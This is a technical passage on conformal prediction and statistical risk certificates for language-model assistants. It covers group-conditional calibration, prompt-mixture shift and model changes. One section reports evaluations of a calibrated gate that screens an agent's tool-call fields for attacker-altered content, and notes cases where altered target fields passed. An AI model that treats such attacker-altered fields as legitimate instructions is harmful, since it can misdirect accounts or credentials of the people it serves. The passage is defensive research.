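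Text meets the theorem's condition on atoms only approximately, because a prompt is a finite string of characters and each possible prompt may have a small probability of its own. The proof still works with a small correction. If a prompt makes up a share p of the traffic, changing its correct answer affects a calibration set of n prompts only if the prompt appears there, which has probability at most np. The prediction set for that prompt must therefore include each possible answer with probability at least 1 − α − np. With 999 calibration prompts and a 95% target, this lower bound is 94.9% for a prompt that makes up one in a million. Greetings and popular questions may repeat often enough to make the bound uninformative, but long prompts that include a pasted document or an earlier conversation rarely do. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal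 Sampling* (2026) also treats a guarantee for every prompt as impossible in finite samples without strong assumptions.

The same argument proves an analogous result for an assistant that can abstain. Suppose the company wants a joint risk of at most 5% on every prompt, whatever the distribution. Take a prompt that almost never occurs in calibration sets, and imagine a population in which the assistant's draft answer to it is always wrong. The risk on that prompt is then the probability that the assistant shows the draft, so that probability must be at most 5%. The calibration data would almost always look the same if the draft were right, so the assistant can show a correct draft only about 5% of the time too, which is about as well as the company could do by withholding 95% of drafts at random.

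Guaranteeing the selective risk for every prompt would be even stricter, since the assistant could almost never show such a draft. For the same reason, a filter that guaranteed an answer free of unsupported claims for every prompt would nearly always have to delete the whole answer.

A method can also abstain when a developer asks for much less than a guarantee for every input. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* describes a method that controls risk for a limited set of groups. If the model isn't accurate enough for a useful share of its answers to pass, the method "correctly, but uninformatively, abstains".

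The result on VC dimension has an analogue for language models. A model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers, and a company might want to protect every group of prompts that a flat boundary in that space could separate from the rest. With 999 calibration prompts, a list of 1,999 numbers is enough to reach the VC dimension at which the lower bound applies, and many models use several thousand. The theorem assumes that inputs vary continuously, which text does not, so the analogy only suggests that a small calibration set may not be enough to protect every group a simple classifier could find.

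None of these results implies that the risk on any particular prompt is high. A company that cares about one prompt can ask an expert for the correct answer and run the assistant on that prompt many times. The usual 59 runs without a failure would certify a 5% target for that prompt, but the company could then use the expert's answer instead of the assistant's.

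## Which partial conditional guarantees are possible, and what do they cost?

A useful guarantee is possible for each of a short list of groups, although the impossibility theorem rules one out for every individual prompt. The simplest method treats each group as a separate population. The company sorts its calibration prompts into general, coding and dose questions, applies the usual rule to each group, and gives the assistant three cutoffs instead of one. Statisticians call this Mondrian calibration. The rank argument works within each group because a new dose question, for example, is exchangeable with the dose questions in the calibration set.

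### What a separate certificate costs

The 999 calibration prompts contain only about 20 dose questions. With 20 cases, conformal risk control can meet a 5% target only if the cutoff lets no wrong answers through, because a single one raises the bound to 2/21, or 9.5%. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration draws. The risk on dose questions has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points across draws and exceeds 10% in about one draw in eight.

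To certify the deployed cutoff, the company needs at least 59 dose questions without a failure. Dose questions make up 2% of traffic, so it would need about 2,950 random prompts on average to find 59, and about 3,600 to have a 95% chance of finding that many. If software can recognise a dose question from the prompt, the company's experts need to label only the dose questions. The certificate is still valid as long as the company picks these at random from all the dose questions that the software recognises.

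Each further group needs its own cases. To certify three groups together at 95% confidence, the company applies the Bonferroni correction, which raises the minimum from 59 clean cases per group to 80, or 240 in total. For 100 groups, the minimum is 149 per group and 14,900 in total. Most of the increase comes from the number of groups, since the correction multiplies the minimum per group by only about 2.5.

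The company also has to withhold more answers. In the running example, 60% of dose questions end with the user seeing a wrong answer, and the new cutoff has to reduce that to 5%. If the doubt score doesn't distinguish right doses from wrong ones, the assistant has to withhold eleven of every twelve dose answers it now shows, including correct ones.

Separate calibration can also weaken protection for easy groups, as in the heart-attack study. Here the failure rate on general questions could rise from 3% to 5%, unless the company uses the stricter of the common and separate cutoffs.

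### Groups that overlap

Mondrian calibration requires groups that don't overlap, but a dose question may also be in Spanish and come from a new user. Making a separate group for every combination of attributes removes the overlap but soon leaves too little data in each group. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, so 999 prompts would average less than one per combination.

Barber and colleagues instead calibrate a threshold for each group and give every case the most cautious threshold among the groups it belongs to. This method is valid but more cautious than necessary. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* on simulated data with 20 overlapping groups and on predictions of income from US census records. Coverage was far above the 90% target for nearly all the simulated groups and some of the census groups, and the prediction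 sets were generally much larger than those of other methods.

A more efficient solution comes from Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. They start by rewriting conditional coverage as a family of weighted averages. Coverage is exactly 1 − α at almost every input if and only if

E[w(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every weight function w, where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. If w is 1 everywhere, the equation is the marginal guarantee. If w is 1 for dose questions and 0 for everything else, it gives the right coverage for dose questions. No useful method can satisfy the equation for all weight functions, so Gibbs and colleagues choose a class of them with a limited number of dimensions, d. The class contains every weighted sum of d fixed features of the input. With one feature for each group,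 d is the number of groups.

The threshold is a function from the same class. A prompt's threshold is then the sum of one number for each group it belongs to, so a dose question in Spanish gets the dose number plus the Spanish number. To fit these numbers, the method uses quantile regression with the pinball loss, which charges 1 − α for each unit by which a score lies above the threshold and α for each unit by which it lies below. For a new prompt, the procedure is:

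1. Take a possible answer and compute its score.
2. Add the new prompt to the calibration set with that score.
3. Fit the threshold function to all n + 1 cases by minimising the total pinball loss.
4. Include the answer in the prediction set if its score is at most the fitted threshold for the new prompt.

Gibbs and colleagues also give an algorithm that avoids refitting for every possible answer. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the threshold is a single constant.

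To see why this protects each group, suppose we raise the threshold slightly for all dose questions. The loss falls by 1 − α per unit for each dose score above the threshold and rises by α per unit for each one below it. These effects cancel at the minimum, so a share α of the dose scores lies above the threshold. The new prompt enters the regression like any other case, and by exchangeability it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. If it is a dose question, its correct answer therefore scores above the threshold with probability α.

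This argument ignores scores that lie exactly on the threshold, which count as covered. If the scores are continuous, there are at most d of them. For a group with share π, coverage is therefore at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + d/((n + 1)π).

The lower limit holds without the continuity condition. With four groups (the three topics plus Spanish) and 999 prompts, coverage can exceed the target by up to 0.4 percentage points for general questions, 5 for coding questions and 20 for dose questions. The theorem therefore allows sets for dose questions that contain every possible answer. A randomised version removes the excess and gives coverage of exactly 1 − α in every group.

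In one simulation, Gibbs and colleagues sought the target coverage within each of the 55 intervals formed by pairs of eleven points on a line. Split conformal prediction reached the target only on average, while their method reached it within the intervals by widening the prediction band where the data were noisier.

When d reaches n + 1, the method stops being useful because the regression can pass through every point, whatever score the new prompt has, and so it accepts every answer. For richer classes, such as certain smooth weight functions, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty that limits how much the threshold function can bend. The penalty moves coverage away from the target by an amount that depends on the weight function. The method can estimate that amount and show a user that coverage near some input is, say, 86% instead of 90%.

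### Guarantees for the deployed thresholds

The guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues averages over calibration draws, so it has the same weakness as the conformal certificate in the running example. The other main approach, multivalid prediction, gives a guarantee for the threshold function in use. BatchGCP, one of two such methods developed by Jung and colleagues, fits the same kind of quantile regression but leaves out the new prompt. With high probability over the calibration draw, its coverage is close to the target in every group.

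BatchMVP also conditions on the threshold, aiming for 90% coverage among the dose questions that receive any given threshold. This rules out reaching the target by returning every answer most of the time and nothing otherwise. The algorithm finds the combination of group and threshold that contributes most to the error, shifts the threshold for those cases, and repeats until the remaining error is small. On census data from California, this took about 11 rounds on average. Both methods came close to 90% coverage in every group in that data, and BatchGCP was slightly more accurate.

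Their proofs assume that scores don't bunch together in a narrow range. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) also describes this smoothness condition as a limit of multivalid methods, though Jung and colleagues note that adding a little random noise to the scores can enforce it. Small samples are a bigger practical problem. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, plain quantile regression fell noticeably short of its target when there were 5% or 10% as many groups as calibration cases. For the company's 999 prompts, that would be about 50 or 100 groups. Min and colleagues describe a version of BatchGCP that includes the new case in the fit and then adds a conformal correction.

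Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, removed the smoothness condition and found how fast the error shrinks. With high probability, the miscoverage in every group exceeds α by at most about

√(α · d · log n / (n · π)),

apart from a constant factor and a term that is smaller in large samples. The product nπ is the number of calibration cases in the group, so halving the excess takes about four times as many of them. If we set the constant to 1 and drop the logarithm, four groups and 999 prompts give an excess of about 1.5 points for general questions, 5 points for coding questions and 10 points for dose questions. Reducing the last figure to 1 point would take about 100,000 random prompts. These numbers are only a guide to scale, because the theorem doesn't specify the constant.

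A better algorithm is unlikely to improve much on this result. Duchi compares it with a known lower bound for methods that set a threshold for each input, and the two depend on n, d and α in the same way, up to logarithmic factors.

### Guarantees without named groups

A company that can't list its groups in advance could ask for low miscoverage around most prompts. Lee and Ren (2025) offer a guarantee of this kind in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*. In one version, they average the miscoverage over inputs similar to a given one and bound the L^k norm of these local averages, which is the k-th root of the average of their k-th powers. With k = 1, this is the ordinary average. A larger k gives more weight to the worst neighbourhoods, and Lee and Ren mainly use k = 2.

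If the L² norm of miscoverage across neighbourhoods is at most 5%, at most 4% of neighbourhoods can have miscoverage of 25% or more, because (5/25)² is 0.04. An ordinary average of 5% would allow up to 20% to do so. The guarantee holds at every sample size and for any distribution. But dose questions make up only 2% of prompts, so all of them could fall within that 4%. The stricter target also tends to require larger sets when coverage is uneven. In simulations where ordinary conformal prediction already had even coverage, the two methods produced sets of about the same size.

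*ReCIRC* (Resende, Graziadei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary average guarantee but tries to spread the risk more evenly across inputs. The same cutoff can carry different risks for different inputs. For example, a doubt score of 0.3 might go with a 2% risk on a general question and a 50% risk on a dose question. The method first trains a model on a separate labelled dataset to predict the loss on each input at each cutoff. For any risk budget, it then gives each input the loosest cutoff that keeps the predicted risk within the budget. Conformal risk control chooses the budget the way it would normally choose a cutoff.

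The finite-sample guarantee is marginal, so it bounds only the average risk. That risk is at most α however bad the predictions are, because a larger budget can only loosen the cutoffs and the usual proof applies. The risk for each input is controlled only approximately, depending on how accurate the predictions are. If the model wrongly predicts that dose questions are safe, the failure rate on them can still be 60% under a valid 5% certificate. Resende and colleagues provide a check that compares predicted and actual losses within groups, using only the calibration set.

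They tested the method on three simulated and five real problems, and it had the lowest average risk in the worst group in all eight. In a task outlining polyps in medical images, the share of missed pixels rose sharply on difficult images under a single cutoff but stayed near the 10% target under their method. The effect on the size of the predictions varied by application.

### Claims and answers from language models

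Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) were the first to fully apply the weighted-average approach to a language model's claims, in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. They extended the method of Gibbs and colleagues to any loss that never rises as a filter gets stricter, and used it to improve the claim filter of Mohri and Hashimoto.

In one experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. A filter then deleted doubtful claims, and a biography counted as a failure if more than three false claims remained. A filter with one threshold for everyone was substantially less reliable for people whose pages had few views, about whom the model had probably seen less text in training. The new method varied the threshold with page views, keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones, so its failure rate stayed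 close to the target at every level of popularity.

The formal guarantee in this experiment covered weights that are cubic polynomials in the number of page views, so d was only 4. Cherian and colleagues also checked the results in separate bands of popularity, such as pages with fewer than 100 views. Failure rates were even across these bands, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this because the bands were not in the class of weights. The experiment allowed three false claims because the confidence scores were so weak on biographies that the method could rarely offer more than a 50% chance of no false claims without deleting too much.

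A second experiment, on medical questions, required a 90% chance that the filtered answer contained no false claims. A filter using a standard confidence score kept 24% of claims on average. Cherian and colleagues then combined four existing scores, training the combination to keep as many claims as possible after the conditional calibration. This raised the average to 39%, so the filter still deleted most claims.

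The method therefore lets the promised probability vary as well. For each question, it estimates the probability it can promise while keeping at least 70% of the claims, and reports that probability with the answer. In one example, a 90% guarantee removed nearly all of an answer about the shingles vaccine, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%, partly because the method never offers less than 50%. The theorem ensures that these probabilities are accurate on average. Among answers given a probability between 70% and 80%, for example, between 70% and 80% are fully correct, and the same can hold within each named group.

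Whether this is better than deletion depends on what the reader needs the answer for. A promise of 63% means that more than a third of such answers contain at least one false claim, and the reader doesn't know which. That may be acceptable for holiday suggestions, but a mostly empty answer may be safer when the question is about a medication dose.

Models also supplied most of the labels. In the medical experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer, and models produced some of the reference answers too. The calibration works with any model, but GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the shares of claims kept are a poor guide to current systems.

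Later work has moved from filtering claims to choosing among whole answers. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* describes Conditional Factuality Control. A language model generates several answers to a prompt, a second model scores them, and the method keeps those that pass a threshold. The threshold depends on features of the prompt, such as how poorly the second model rates the answers overall. The retained set is guaranteed to contain at least one correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds under every non-negative weight in the chosen class, averaged over calibration draws.

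A variant gives a high-probability guarantee for the deployed threshold, but this guarantee averages over all prompts, so it may not hold within a particular group. The proof also has a gap, because it applies a coverage theorem for unpenalised regression to penalised regression, and Gibbs and colleagues showed that a penalty can shift coverage.

On school mathematics problems with a 95% target, a single threshold covered only 80% of problems in the worst group and kept 4.7 answers on average. Conditional Factuality Control raised that group's coverage to 88% with 2.4 answers. However, a simple baseline that kept one answer per problem covered 87% of its worst group and 96% of problems overall, so the more complex method gained little here. On trivia questions with an 80% target, the method's basic version, which cuts the set short after the best accepted answer, reached only 76% overall.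 The theorem applies to the full set, which reached 79.6% overall and 76% in the worse of two groups, compared with 65% for a single threshold. Both tests used answers from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which is far behind current models.

### Separate budgets for an agent's tool calls

When an agent acts through other software, the groups can be parts of an action. Rahman and colleagues group an action's fields by role. A "target" field holds a recipient or an account, and other roles include credentials, commands and ordinary content. Each role has its own threshold, which is a form of Mondrian calibration, and its own budget for violations, meaning altered fields that get past the gate. Each budget holds for a new field in its role, averaged over calibration draws, as long as the field is exchangeable with the calibration fields in that role.

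In Rahman and colleagues' tests, target fields make up about 12% of all fields. By the α/π bound, a 1% budget for all fields together allows violations in up to about 8% of target fields. They prove that a gate can't rule this out if its calibration uses only the total loss and ignores roles. To guarantee 1% for target fields, such a gate would have to hold the overall rate to about 0.12%. On one benchmark with a 10% overall budget, a gate of this kind kept the overall violation rate at 2.9% but let through every target field that an attacker had altered.

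With separate thresholds and a 1% budget, the violation rate for target fields was at most 0.3% on each of six models, but the agents' measured utility fell sharply, to between 9% and 15%. Most of the single-threshold alternatives kept more utility but exceeded the budget on at least one model. These figures also rely on a diagnostic score with access to the attacker's text, which no deployed gate could have.

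The calibration sets held between 0 and 22 credential fields, too few to certify credentials separately. The smallest budget a role can have is 1/(n + 1), where n is its number of calibration fields, so even with 22 fields the budget cannot be lower than about 4.3%. Rahman and colleagues therefore pool credentials with other high-risk roles, and the guarantee applies only to the pool as a whole. The violation rate in credential fields can still exceed the budget if the rate in the pool's other fields is low.

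### Who chooses the groups

Someone has to choose the groups, and the available data influence the choice. Jung and colleagues used census records with nine codes for race. They defined groups for only the five codes with the most data, so people with the other four had a guarantee only as men or as women. The bands of difficulty in Conditional Factuality Control come from model scores, and few users would recognise them as groups they belong to.

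A guarantee for each group on the list doesn't extend to combinations of groups. Suppose a fifth of dose questions are in Spanish. A 5% certificate for dose questions and another for Spanish prompts still allow a 25% failure rate on dose questions in Spanish. The company could add these questions as a separate group, but they make up only 0.4% of prompts, so finding 59 of them would take about 14,750 random prompts.

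The system also has to recognise which questions or users belong to a group. If the company's software detects 80% of dose questions, the 5% certificate applies only to those. The other 20%, which might use slang or a brand name, get the looser cutoff for general questions. They are rare enough that all of them could fail without violating the certificate for general questions, so the true failure rate for dose questions could be as high as 24%. Some attributes, such as a user's age, may not be visible to the system. The company could ask a sample of users for their age and test the common cutoff on the older ones, but it couldn't give older users a stricter cutoff without knowing who they are.

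Finally, to certify dose questions in Spanish, the company would need experts who know the medicines and can read Spanish to mark the answers.

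## What happens to a certificate when the mix of prompts changes?

The assistant's risk is a weighted average of its risks on different kinds of prompt. If π_g is a group's share of the traffic and r_g its failure rate, the overall risk is the sum of π_g · r_g over all groups. In the running example that came to 4.7%. Suppose a pharmacy chain then adds the assistant to its website, and the prompt mixture moves from 90% general, 8% coding and 2% dose questions to 70%, 15% and 15%. The model, the cutoff and the failure rate on each topic stay the same, but the risk becomes

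0.70 × 3% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.15 × 60% = 12.6%.

Dose questions contribute 9 of those 12.6 points. A far smaller change in the mix would also push the risk above the certified 5%. If general and coding questions keep their relative shares, this happens once dose questions make up slightly more than 2.5% of the traffic.

The company can calculate an upper limit on the new risk if it knows each topic's old and new shares, even without failure rates by topic. Suppose the old risk was exactly 5%. Dose questions are now 7.5 times as common as before and coding questions 1.9 times as common, so the new risk is highest if every dose question failed and all the other failures were on coding questions. In that case, the new risk would be 20.6%.

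The worst-case risk over all possible mixtures is the failure rate of the worst group, here 60%, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest component and equals it when all the traffic comes from that group. The risk is therefore at most 5% under every mixture only if it is at most 5% in every group, so a company that wants protection against any mixture needs a certificate for each group. If the company can assume that dose questions will stay below 5% of traffic and coding questions below 20%, the worst case falls to 7.25%.

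### Where the calibration mixture comes from

The designers of a benchmark choose its mix of prompts. A test with equal numbers of general, coding and dose questions would put the same assistant's risk at 24%. The problem can also arise within one subject. Chen and Li found that their cutoff missed its target on a second collection of mathematics problems.

Old logs come closer to real use, but they describe past users, and a new customer or feature can change what people ask. Red-team prompts, which testers write to provoke harmful output, have a different bias. A certificate based on them is not necessarily cautious, because a model that refuses every request for a weapon recipe can pass such a test and still give wrong medication doses.

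Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, say that developers typically calibrate on historical or benchmark data while user behaviour keeps changing. They don't measure how fast it changes in a real assistant's traffic, and neither do the experiments described below, which all use public datasets or simulations.

A company can measure the change in its own traffic, because sorting prompts by topic doesn't require experts to mark the answers. In the example, a change of about half a percentage point is enough to invalidate the certificate. To estimate a 2% share that precisely, the company has to sort about 3,000 recent prompts.

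### Reweighting the old labels

If the company knows how the mixture has changed, it can often keep its labels and change how much each one counts. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted split conformal prediction in this way:

1. For each calibration prompt, compute the likelihood ratio w, which is the probability of that prompt in the new traffic divided by its probability in the old traffic. In the example, w is 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 for general questions, 1.875 for coding questions and 7.5 for dose questions.
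2. Compute w for the new prompt as well.
3. Divide all n + 1 ratios by their sum, so that the resulting weights add up to 1.
4. Attach each calibration prompt's weight to its score, and attach the new prompt's weight to an infinitely high score.
5. Set the threshold at the smallest score that has at least 1 − α of the total weight at or below it.

If the mixture hasn't changed, every weight is 1/(n + 1) and the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction.

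The proof adapts the earlier rank argument. Under exchangeability, each of the 1,000 prompts is equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, the probabilities are proportional to w, so a given dose question is 9.6 times as likely to be the new prompt as a given general question. The weights are these probabilities, so the new score exceeds the threshold with probability at most α.

Conformal risk control can use the same weights. The 47 wrong answers in the calibration set (27 general, 8 coding and 12 dose) now count as

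27 × 0.78 + 8 × 1.875 + 12 × 7.5 = 126,

which is 12.6% of 999. The company learns its new risk without labelling anything. To get back to 5%, it has to tighten the cutoff until the weighted total is at most about 49 when the next prompt is a general question, or 43 when it is a dose question.

The method assumes covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of failure on any given input stays the same. A change in the model or its settings can break this assumption. Using topic shares as weights also requires that the mix of prompts within each topic stay the same. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of two hospitals with different proportions of men and women. If male patients are alike at both hospitals, and female patients are too, the likelihood ratio for each sex is the ratio of its shares at the two hospitals. The company's pharmacy customers might ask about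 children's doses where earlier users asked about their own, and the ratio of 7.5 would then be wrong for both kinds of question.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90% coverage. When they changed the mix of test cases, coverage without weights fell to 82.2%. The correct weights raised it to 90.8%, though coverage varied more between trials.

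### How much information is left

Coverage varies more because a few heavily weighted cases now determine much of the result. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the example, the ratios add up to 999 and their squares to about 1,949, so the 999 labelled prompts have an effective sample size of about 510. Tibshirani and colleagues found that ordinary conformal prediction, with its sample size reduced in this way, had almost the same spread in coverage as the weighted method.

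The rule does not account for where the failures are, and here they are concentrated in the group with the largest weights. The weighted estimate of 12.6% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, the same as about 190 fresh prompts from the new traffic would give. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, found a similar problem in 640 simulated settings. The effective sample size had almost no correlation (0.03) with the number of labels their method needed. A version computed only from the inputs the system answers had a correlation of 0.94, which fell to 0.50 in a second family of simulations.

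More labels help most in the group that has grown. If the company labelled another 130 dose questions and weighted each topic's failure rate by its new share, the standard error would fall to 0.9 points. A new random sample of 999 prompts would give a standard error of 1.1 points.

### Estimated weights and unfamiliar prompts

The company will rarely know the likelihood ratios exactly. It can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from recent, unlabelled ones. With equal numbers of each, a prompt that the classifier gives an 80% probability of being recent gets a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

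The finite-sample guarantee no longer holds automatically when the ratios are estimated. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that coverage is correct only if the ratios are exact or close to it. If the company estimated the new shares at 10% for dose questions and 75% for general questions, it would calculate its risk as 9.8% instead of 12.6%, and a cutoff based on that figure would be too loose.

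In the wing-section data, estimated weights worked well, with average coverage of 91.0%. The test was favourable because there were only five input features and the shift had exactly the form that one of the two classifiers assumes. Even so, the other classifier sometimes gave a 100% probability that a case was new, which implied an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues had to cap its probabilities at 99%.

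Likelihood ratios are much harder to estimate for text. Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible for raw prompts because there are so many possible prompts. They first convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning, and estimate the ratios from those. After a large shift, a new prompt can still have a far higher ratio than any calibration prompt. Most of the weight then falls on the infinitely high score, and the prediction set contains every possible answer.

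In the company's case, the method can't rule out any answers to a prompt whose ratio exceeds about 53, because more than 5% of the total weight then falls on the infinite score. If dose questions had risen from 0.1% of traffic to 15%, their ratio would be 150, so the method couldn't rule out any answers to them.

A kind of prompt that never occurred in the old traffic can't be reweighted, because its ratio has a zero in the denominator. If legal questions appear for the first time and make up 5% of the new traffic, the old labels contain no information about them. The system could fail on all of them, which would add as much as 5 percentage points to the risk. The company can label some legal questions or have the system abstain on them.

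Lin and colleagues avoid the oversized sets by replacing the new prompt's weight with a fixed one, by default the largest weight in the calibration set. In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, this gave more reliable coverage than standard conformal prediction. But a very large weight for the new prompt is a sign that the calibration data contain little that resembles it, and replacing the weight removes that sign.

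### Bounding the worst outcomes after a shift

The average loss can also be low even when a few responses are very bad. Prompt Risk Control, which Zollo and colleagues first posted in 2023, can bound quantiles of the loss, such as the toxicity score that 92.5% of responses stay below. To handle covariate shift, it combines old labelled prompts with new unlabelled ones.

The method draws a smaller sample with the new mixture from the old one by keeping each labelled prompt with a probability proportional to its likelihood ratio. In the running example, it would keep all 20 dose questions, a quarter of the coding questions and about a tenth of the general ones. That leaves about 133 prompts in the proportions 70/15/15, to which ordinary bounds apply. The smaller sample makes the test much stricter, because the binomial test for a 5% risk allows only 2 failures among 133 prompts, compared with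 38 among 999.

Zollo and colleagues allow for uncertainty in the ratios by computing an interval for each one and loosening the final bound accordingly. The chance that the intervals are wrong adds to the usual confidence error. The intervals rely on an assumption about how smoothly the probabilities vary between inputs, so the result is not fully distribution-free.

The main experiment on shifted data is now mostly of historical interest because it used Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model that current systems have far surpassed. The goal was to bound the median toxicity on about 39,000 unscored red-team prompts, using toxicity scores from 40,000 ordinary conversations.

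| | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound from ordinary conversations, no correction | 0.00078 |
| Actual value on red-team prompts | 0.00083 |
| Bound corrected for the shift | 0.01541 |

The uncorrected bound failed narrowly, while the corrected bound held but was about 19 times the actual value. A median also doesn't measure how toxic the worst responses are, which is usually the main concern with hostile prompts. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that even the corrected bound needs unlabelled prompts from the same source as the future ones.

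### Known groups in unknown proportions

A company may know which groups its prompts come from without knowing their future shares. For this case, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a prompt belongs to each group. If the classifier gives a prompt a 60% chance of being a dose question and a 40% chance of being a general one, the method uses the threshold that would give 95% coverage on a 60/40 mixture of the two groups. Another version averages the classifier's estimates over a batch of new prompts and sets one threshold for the batch.

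The guarantee depends on the classifier. The version with a threshold for each prompt holds if the classifier is multicalibrated. This means, for example, that in every possible stream of prompts, 60% of those given a 60% chance of being dose questions are dose questions. The batch version needs only multiaccuracy, which means that the average estimate for each group matches its true share in every stream.

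Wang and colleagues regard multiaccuracy as easy to satisfy, citing evidence that well-trained models tend to be fairly well calibrated across groups. But if the possible streams include one made up only of dose questions, the classifier's average estimate on that stream must be 100%, which means it must recognise every dose question with certainty. A guarantee for every mixture therefore requires the classifier to recognise the groups almost perfectly.

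In practice, imperfect classifiers still helped. Wang and colleagues divided photographs into 26 groups and tested 100 random mixtures with a coverage target of 95%. Standard conformal prediction fell short on some mixtures, while their methods stayed close to the target on all of them. Calibrating for the worst group met the target on every mixture, but coverage was far higher than necessary.

They also tried a version without group labels, for which they proved no guarantee. It gives more weight to calibration examples whose embeddings are similar to the new prompt's. They tested it on detecting false answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using mixtures of trivia and mathematics questions. On average, both this version and the standard method caught roughly the intended share of false answers, but the standard method's results varied much more between mixtures.

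In *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, Yang and Jin (2026) remove the need to identify a prompt's group after calibration. They calibrate a prediction set on each group separately and return the union of the sets. The union contains the set for the prompt's own group, so it has at least the target coverage for every group, and therefore for every mixture of them, at any sample size. An assistant that abstains would do the equivalent by applying the strictest group's cutoff to every prompt. The company would then withhold many correct general answers because the assistant is less reliable on questions about doses.

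The union can be large, especially when the groups tend to have different answers. Yang and Jin reduce its size by learning one score that accounts for all the groups. In a simulation with three groups, this made the sets 34% smaller on average than a simple union of standard sets.

Their tests on real data also show that calibration on one group can transfer poorly to another. When the task was to predict wealth in urban and rural areas, calibrating on one kind of area and predicting for the other reduced coverage to about 60%, against a 90% target. The union method kept coverage close to the target in both. Its guarantee covers only mixtures of the groups in the calibration data, so it can still fail if a new topic appears or the prompts within a topic change.

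### When the right answer is to refuse a certificate

A shift also affects the selective risk, which is the average loss per answer shown. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, bound this risk for a batch of new cases. Under covariate shift, their guarantee holds in finite samples if the likelihood ratios are known, but only in the limit of large samples if the ratios are estimated. A batch with no answers counts as zero risk, so a system can meet the bound by abstaining on everything.

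Liu and colleagues add a minimum answer rate. A company might require that the assistant answer at least 60% of the new traffic and that at most 10% of those answers be wrong. Their procedure either certifies a cutoff that meets both requirements or certifies none. It tests the error rate on old labelled prompts and the answer rate on new unlabelled ones.

They prove that no valid procedure can do this reliably if it knows only an upper limit on the likelihood ratios. However much data there is, in some cases a suitable cutoff exists but the procedure will usually refuse anyway. When prompts rarely repeat, the data can't show whether the prompts that fail are also the ones that have become more common. The company therefore has to divide prompts into groups in advance, for example by topic and doubt score, and assume that the likelihood ratio is the same throughout each group.

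Estimating even these few ratios takes a lot of data. In 1,024 simulated settings, the version of the procedure that was given the ratios issued certificates in 583, while the version that estimated them did so in only 8. Neither issued a false certificate. In one setting, the version with estimated ratios needed 64 times as much data to certify every time. The number of labels needed also roughly quadruples each time the gap between the required answer rate and the highest rate the system can achieve is halved.

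Liu and colleagues then calibrated on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and tried to certify performance on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories. They required an answer rate of 60% and an error rate of at most 10%. In 1,000 runs for each of two models, the procedure never issued a certificate. After checking the NewsQA answers, they estimated that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters could answer only about 5% of the questions within the error limit, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 21%. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact approved a cutoff for the Llama model in 99.9% of runs, and about 28% of the answers that passed the cutoff were wrong.

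## What happens when the system, or the way it fails, changes after calibration?

Suppose the company replaces the assistant's model with a cheaper version, and the failure rate on general questions rises from 3% to 6%. Users ask the same questions as before, but the risk rises from 4.7% to 7.4%. Likelihood-ratio weighting can't detect this. The prompt mixture hasn't changed, so every ratio is 1, and the weighted calculation still returns 4.7% because its labels come from the old model.

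The same thing can happen when the company changes nothing. If a regulator halves the recommended dose of a drug, an answer that gives the old dose becomes wrong.

A change in the doubt score can also raise the risk, even if the model makes no new mistakes. In the original calibration example, 120 of the 999 drafts were wrong, and the cutoff withheld at least 71 of them. If a software update lowers the scores of wrong drafts, some of the withheld ones will reach users. If all 120 wrong drafts reach users, the risk is 12%.

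### A limit on the damage

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. When the prompt mixture moved from 90% general, 8% coding and 2% dose questions to 70%, 15% and 15%, the largest difference was in the probability that a prompt is not a general question, which rose from 10% to 30%, so the distance was 0.20.

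A failure is also an event, so if the cutoff stays fixed and the distribution of cases (the prompt, the system's output and the correct answer together) moves by a distance d, the risk can rise by at most d. For the changed mixture, the new risk is therefore at most 24.7%. The actual risk was 12.6%.

The main theorem of *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* extends this to data in which every calibration case may come from a different distribution. For split conformal prediction with independent cases, coverage is at least

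1 − α − 2(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1),

where dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of calibration case i and that of the new case. The proof swaps the new case with a calibration case and bounds how much the swap could change the data. The factor of 2 appears because a swap puts two cases out of place. If all the calibration cases come from one distribution, the simpler argument above applies and the loss is at most d.

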